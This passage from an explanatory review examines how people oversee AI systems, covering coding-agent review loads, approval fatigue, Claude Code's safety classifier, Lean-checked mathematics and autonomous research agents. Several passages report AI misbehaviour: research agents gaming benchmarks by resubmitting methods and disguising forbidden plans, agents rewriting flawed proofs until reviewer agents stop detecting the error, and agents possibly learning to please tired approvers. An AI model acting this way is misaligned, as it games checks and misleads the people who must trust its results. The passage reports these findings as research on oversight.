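The real routers performed far worse than this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI. The main difficulty was telling when the AI was wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Routing may have worked better in the Google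 DeepMind study because all the items involved the same task and each confidence score came from dozens of runs.

The researchers also tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. Overall human accuracy changed little. It was 61.7 per cent with the list and 64.5 per cent with the divided question. But where Sonnet was wrong, people with the list were right only 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. Where Gemini was wrong, the divided question lowered accuracy from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

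This kind of help can therefore make people less useful to a router even when it makes them more accurate. With the list, the share of items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent, so even a perfect router would score only about 72 per cent instead of 78. The effect also appeared in a task where mistakes could be dangerous. Unaided people recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 per cent for people with the list and 84.9 per cent for people with the divided question.

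The study didn't establish that the help caused all of these changes, because its comparisons between conditions were observational. The helpers also couldn't search the web, although the models that people were meant to correct could do so on two of the datasets. That may explain part of the harm on factual questions, where the list lowered accuracy on one dataset by 26.3 points.

Unaided people were still worth consulting on these tasks because their errors overlapped less with either model's than the two models' errors did with each other. A person could therefore catch more of a model's errors than a second model could. To keep people's judgements independent, the researchers suggest asking for them before showing any advice. They haven't tested this, and in the earlier trial with 70 clinicians, those who gave their opinion first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

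## Coding agents: people as reviewers and approvers

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and changes a project's files and runs commands. A developer who uses one has to judge the same piece of work at several stages, whereas a rater who checks a sentence judges it once.

### One task, from instructions to merged code

Suppose a developer wants the library's website to refuse room bookings outside opening hours. The table shows the stages such a task typically goes through in 2026.

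| Stage | What the agent does | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Reads them before each task | What the agent needs to know and must never do, such as delete booking records |
| Plan | Reads the code and proposes adding a check to the booking form | Whether this is the right approach |
| Edits and commands | Changes three files, asking permission as it goes | Whether each action is safe |
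| Tests | Runs small programs that try to book rooms at various times | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter, such as public holidays |
| Pull request | Submits the changes as a proposal | Whether the code is correct and clear enough to accept |

Another developer usually reviews the pull request and can comment, ask for changes or approve it. Someone then merges it into the main version of the software. The agent generates the code, while people coordinate in the first two stages and act as critics in the rest.

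Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default needs a developer's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. A developer may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of these approval requests a day.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Some spent a long time on the standing instructions, while others kept the default settings. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They did most of their supervising at the end. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed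 something else. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did, so the interviews are better evidence of what heavy users do than of how common each habit is.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

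Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase. Comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months gave a lower estimate of 1.46 times as much output. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

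Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review on average.

Suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes a day and receives eight pull requests, which allows 15 minutes for each. At 2.09 times the volume, there are nearly 17, which leaves about 7 minutes each. If each also grows from 35 lines to 61, the reviewer has to read more than three and a half times as fast. Spending 15 minutes on each would take over four hours a day, and stopping after two hours would leave more than half unread.

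The company handled this mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so a typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these approvals as before.

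Human work increased, though these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, since careful review had not become any faster.

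Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers are writing fewer comments per line of code. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's. At the company with the mandate, too, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. The problem may be the amount of AI-written code rather than reviewers being more careless with it.

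### What flat revert rates leave out

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If weaker review had let in much more bad code, that share should have risen. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, though, because the reviewers who decide what to merge had changed their own habits.

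The revert figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that review still works. If the share of changes that get reverted stays the same while the number of changes triples, there are three times as many reverts to deal with. The count also doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote each reverted change.

More importantly, a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the whole change. Suppose the library's new booking check ignores public holidays. Nobody may notice until December, when a developer would probably repair the check instead of removing it. The error would never appear in the revert rate. The rate also leaves out undiscovered security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

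Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, to 2.6 times their earlier level compared with 1.8. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. After an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is somewhat reassuring. But the data didn't show which files each fix changed, so the researchers could have missed a link between AI-written code and later fixes.

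Flat reverts could mean that the AI reviewers caught the faults people used to catch, that people had seldom caught such faults, or that missed faults have not surfaced yet. A company could test the first two explanations by planting known errors in pull requests and comparing how many the human and AI reviewers find. This test would not measure whether review still spreads knowledge of the code among the people who will have to change it, which is another of its purposes.

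### From code to software that people use

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier.

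Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone made 180 per cent more commits (small recorded sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions that people can install). Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any marketplace.

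Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that turns it into finished software, and both have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

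output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, but the calculation shows how quickly extra code stops helping when people have no more time to deal with it.

Review is only one possible bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build and when to release it. A release can contain any number of changes, so some developers may be putting more into each release. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

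### How overseeing an agent can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's work makes people worse at reviewing, so hiring more reviewers may not be enough. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the person has to keep approving them for the work to continue. After many routine requests, people stop reading what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts to keep up and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, lose skills they no longer practise.

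Mitchell and her co-authors add that this could affect the agents too. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, tired approvers might reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which could make later approvals even less careful. Their position paper draws on other people's research of varying strength.

Approval fatigue has experimental support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with an agent, without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

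The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who always clicked quickly. Neither problem would easily explain why 86 per cent of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

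Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but this proves little by itself, since most commands are safe.

The evidence for shortcuts comes from self-reports. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming it had followed the plan. They also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both habits save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and one that leaves public holidays out of the booking check may also leave them out of the tests. One developer spent a long time changing a font size because the agent had written the code and the developer didn't understand it well.

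Mitchell and her co-authors cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several centres. It found signs that after the doctors started working with AI, they became worse at spotting abnormalities without it. This is more convincing than interview evidence because it concerns what the doctors did rather than how they felt. But the study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

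Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence covers brain activity during the task and doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. Neither study tested developers, and the evidence they cite for developers is mostly self-reported.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. In Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, which suggests that people are adapting, but in a worrying way.

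### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking people for fewer approvals and making each one matter more. An agent could finish a whole unit of work, such as the booking check with its tests, before showing all the changes together. The closest thing to a test comes from Claude Code, whose users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. People seem to engage more with plans. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, so the difference doesn't prove that fewer requests would make people more careful.

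Another remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. In an experiment published by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, measures that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, though people tended to like those versions less. The trial with 70 clinicians found no such benefit. For code, the effort depends on how much the person has to write down. A developer can note in a minute that the booking check must handle public holidays, but writing a full solution first would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

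Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. It has some experimental support from outside programming. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people who briefly took a task back from an automated system were better at noticing its failures afterwards. Their study was a short laboratory simulation, and a developer may need much longer to relearn an unfamiliar part of a program.

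The colonoscopy result supports regular practice without AI, and Bainbridge recommended something similar for plant operators. But evidence that people lose unused skills doesn't show how much practice would preserve them. A company would have to give up some of the agent's speed without knowing whether one day of practice a month is enough.

Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or move to other work. This measures attention directly, but it is also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff.

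None of these measures will help much if the company rewards people for ignoring them. Under the mandate that He and colleagues studied, management counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who spent an hour finding a serious fault would have lowered the count. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets for people who oversee agents. He and colleagues suggest setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output.

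### Automatic checks in place of routine approvals

If people approve almost everything, a company might do better to let software check the routine requests. Since August 2026, Claude Code has done this by default for many users. In its auto mode, a classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky, and the safe ones go ahead. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

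In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 943 (89.6 per cent).

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test covered only one kind of mistake. The company doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. A check that catches 89 per cent of them would stop about nine, but if it also blocked 1 per cent of the safe commands, it would stop about 100 of those. That is still far fewer interruptions than 10,000 requests for approval. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, and the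 classifier might do worse on subtle ones.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

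The case for automating routine permissions is nevertheless strong, particularly because many developers had already stopped checking them. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For these users, the classifier replaces very little human judgement. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

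The classifier judges only whether an action is safe, not whether the code does what the library wants. It could allow every command in the booking task even if the check ignores public holidays. People still have to catch such errors, and they have to decide which pull requests deserve their limited time.

Some projects already appear to decide which pull requests to review by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. Agents' changes to tests skipped review 69 per cent of the time and their bug fixes 25 per cent, compared with 8 to 14 per cent for people's pull requests. Skipping review of tests can be risky even though a mistake in a test doesn't directly break the product, because the developers in the interviews relied on passing tests to decide whether the rest of the code was correct. If a team relied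 on tests this way and also merged agents' tests without review, it would be trusting an agent's code because of tests that nobody had read.

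## Mathematics and research agents: people choose the problems

A proof checker examines every step of a mathematical argument, whereas a software test tries a program on only a few cases. With a proof checker, people don't have to read every answer a machine produces, but they still have to choose the questions and state them correctly.

### What a proof checker judges

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed.

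A proof checker such as Lean makes an unreliable generator usable. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of a theorem in one attempt out of 100, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and Lean can reject the failures automatically. A mathematician who spent a day checking each attempt would need 300 days and might accept a wrong proof.

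The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, and Lean can't determine whether a theorem matters. Suppose the library wants a proof that its booking program never puts two groups in one room at the same time, and someone writes the statement as "no two accepted bookings overlap". A program that refuses every booking satisfies this statement, so Lean would accept the proof. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues explain in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that only human review can catch a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

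### Twenty-two million questions

The Equational Theories Project began in September 2024 to test how a large group could do mathematics with machine help. It was about magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements into one.

Rock, paper and scissors form a magma if x ⋄ y is the winner and x ⋄ x is x. It obeys the commutative law, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, but not the associative law, x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z. Rock ⋄ (paper ⋄ scissors) is rock, while (rock ⋄ paper) ⋄ scissors is scissors. This one example proves that the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

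The project asked the same question about every ordered pair of the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions, each of which needs a proof if the answer is "yes" or a counterexample if it is "no". More than 50 people shared the work with several kinds of software.

| Who or what | Work |
|---|---|
| Organisers | Set the tasks, reviewed definitions and theorem statements, kept the software running |
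| Contributors | Chose which questions to attack and how, invented constructions, wrote proofs in Lean |
| Search programs and automated provers | Tried small magmas as counterexamples, searched for proofs |
| Lean | Accepted or rejected each formal proof |

Most answers followed from others. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Such deductions left only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications to prove directly, and 586,925 of the 13.9 million false ones to refute directly. Lean checked these, and programs outside Lean worked out the rest.

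Search programs refuted at least 96 per cent of the false implications by trying all roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements. Automated theorem provers, which search for a proof by combining statements according to logical rules, could prove the true implications quickly. But these provers can make mistakes, so contributors wrote programs to translate their output into Lean.

About two dozen false implications needed their own delicate constructions to disprove them. The hardest took several months to settle and formalise, and several people wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. The project answered the last of its main questions on 14 April 2025. In a variant restricted to finite magmas, one question and its mirror image are still open.

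Language models contributed little to the project. They helped write code for its web tools, and ChatGPT guessed a set of rules that settled every question about one law. On most of the hard questions, they offered no ideas beyond what participants could propose themselves. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, so the same project might use language models much more today.

A small neural network learned to predict the answers with 99.7 per cent accuracy. At that rate, about 66,000 answers over the whole project would still be wrong, and the predictions alone wouldn't show which ones.

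### Coordinating fifty volunteers

In earlier open collaborations called Polymath projects, human moderators reviewed and combined the contributions, but they could not have done this for 22 million statements. Lean let the organisers accept proofs from strangers without checking each step themselves, which mattered because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors.

Software also handled the routine coordination, as it did in Soylent. Organisers posted tasks on GitHub, and a contributor claimed one by leaving a comment. The software limited each task to one person at a time and ran Lean on each submission. In a previous Lean project, the mathematician Terence Tao had kept track by hand of who had claimed which task.

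The organisers still had to decide on new tasks, review code, repair the automation and help people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare the job to leading a large laboratory experiment, because an organiser has to understand the whole project but has little time for details. They think they had too few maintainers at first. For example, contributors developed their own theory of free magmas, a standard construction, before anyone realised that Lean's library already had one. By then, switching to the library's version didn't seem worth the effort.

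The subject suited this way of working unusually well, partly because it was easier to divide than many research problems are. A contributor could study a few implications without understanding the rest, and a method that failed on a hard question often settled some easier ones. A dashboard showed how many questions remained.

### What the mathematician does with Google's agents

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for more open-ended work. The mathematician describes a problem to a coordinating agent, which asks questions and then proposes a research question and goals. Once the mathematician approves these, the coordinating agent assigns each goal to one or more workstreams, in which other agents search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs. A report is finished only when all of its reviewer agents approve it, and the mathematician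 can step in at any time.

The system's proofs are informal, so Lean doesn't check them. The reviewers are also language models, so the mathematician is the only independent judge.

Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. A list of rules can define such a group, and the problem is whether every finite group has a list where removing any rule makes the group infinite. One workstream tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. The system first produced a proof in which a reviewer agent found a flaw. Lackenby read it anyway, saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, and he then generalised the result and added examples.

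Lackenby chose the problem and supplied the missing step. He also recognised that a failed proof was worth saving, which a checker that only accepts or rejects proofs can't do. The agents also helped direct the work. One workstream was about to finish with a new conjecture when a reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the original one.

Another user, Semon Rezchikov, obtained a lemma that held up under careful checking. He also learned quickly that a different approach, on which he "could have easily spent a week", was a dead end.

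These cases show how people can help but not how often they do, because Zheng and colleagues chose them from the successes. They also report that other users found the system less effective. Without human help, the system solved 23 of 48 very difficult test problems (48 per cent). The underlying model solved 19 per cent, but used less computing. No experiment compared the system's results with and without a mathematician.

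Reviewer agents are also a weaker safeguard than Lean. Sometimes an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues say this is fairly rare, but people can also find the resulting proof hard to untangle. At other times the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with each revision. Early users learned to recognise these cases and trust the output less.

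### Generating proofs faster than experts can read them

Zheng and colleagues warn that a system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. Mathematicians could face the same overload as reviewers of AI-written code. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether the attempts are correct without expert review.

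Formal proofs relieve only part of this burden. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The company said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model formalised the arguments.

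The paper was nearly 250 pages long, and experts spent the following days reading it. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. Lean could not have caught the missing citations, because a proof can be correct without being new or crediting the right people.

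### Research without a mechanical judge

In most research, no program can decide whether a question has been answered well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work. They took the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

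The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could succeed. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

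The agents failed mainly as coordinators. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the authors did, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to go back and try something else. It is less clear how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have reached the same verdicts.

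The original authors knew that an agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures, though this agent used up its budget in just over two days. They didn't test whether a person could have rescued the work by reading the first bad review and telling the agent to start again. Lackenby's experience suggests that even a brief intervention by an expert can matter a great deal.

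### When a benchmark does the judging

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and received scores from several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

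The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat that idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck probably raised it. If all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would still put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, according to the formula for choosing among drafts. The best of four ideas, roughly the number people supplied for each behaviour, would be about 1.0 standard deviation above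 the average.

The researchers instead take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Another comparison also supports leaving the search to agents, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. However, both sets of agents had read the same research literature, so they had already benefited from people's ideas.

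A benchmark is a much less reliable judge than Lean. A mediocre training method may score higher by luck when someone resubmits it, whereas Lean will reject an incorrect proof every time. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of which were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a better score. Others imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten behaviours. This is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit the visible tests.

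But someone must know about a problem before they can build a benchmark for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to judge, convincing results could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Such a paper would be more dangerous than those produced by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which experts could easily reject.

### Badly posed problems, lost understanding and too many threads

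The Equational Theories Project includes an example of a badly posed problem. Contributors wanted to give a prover the fact that, in the table of a finite magma's operation, every column is free of repeats exactly when every column contains every element. In the prover's notation, leaving out "for all" on each side makes the statement mean that every column is free of repeats and contains every element, which is true of some magmas but not of most.

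With that false assumption, a prover can "prove" things that don't follow. Mistakes like this produced false proofs of the one finite question still open. Lean can reject such a proof once someone translates it, but by then people have already spent time on it.

Agents can sometimes correct the question they are given. Gergely Bérczi gave Google's system a set of conjectures about sequences of numbers, with background notes and suggested approaches. The agents calculated some examples and found that one conjecture was false in the first two cases. They restricted it to the larger cases and wrote a proof, which people were still checking when Zheng and colleagues published their paper. Calculating examples exposed this mistake, but it would not have shown whether Bérczi was asking the most useful question.

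People can also understand less of an argument when machines produce parts of it. Mathematicians normally learn which steps are solid by drafting and revising, and Zheng and colleagues worry that users will miss this if agents work out of sight. Their system adds margin notes showing where claims came from and which ones the reviewers disputed. One note led Bérczi to an important insight, but nobody has tested whether the notes give users the understanding they would have gained by writing the proof.

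Solving problems quickly may also prevent people from discovering useful ideas. Participants in the Equational Theories Project developed a sophisticated theory of one law before someone found finite counterexamples that answered the same questions. Bolan and colleagues say they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. They also suspect they missed some interesting, readable proofs by using automated provers so early.

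Tao sees a similar danger for mathematics as a whole. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it, before the original project has had time to develop. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. Projects like this one, whose volunteers relied on a public list of unsolved questions, would then be harder to organise.

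The evidence that coordinators have too many threads to follow is more indirect. Zheng and colleagues found that a long chat becomes unusable when it mixes decisions about strategy with messages from many agents. Their system therefore mainly shows the user the coordinating agent's reports and gives details on request. This makes the work easier to follow, but the user depends on the coordinating agent to recognise what is important.

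Chen and colleagues' agents produced too many methods for people to inspect by rerunning each one. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing the results, and a monitoring program compared the paper with the code. A person can understand any one method by reading its paper, but reading all 1,601 would still be a large job.

Even a single paper can contain too much for its reader to sort through. Viet Nguyen, one of the experts who reviewed the agents' work for Kirgis and colleagues, complained that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".
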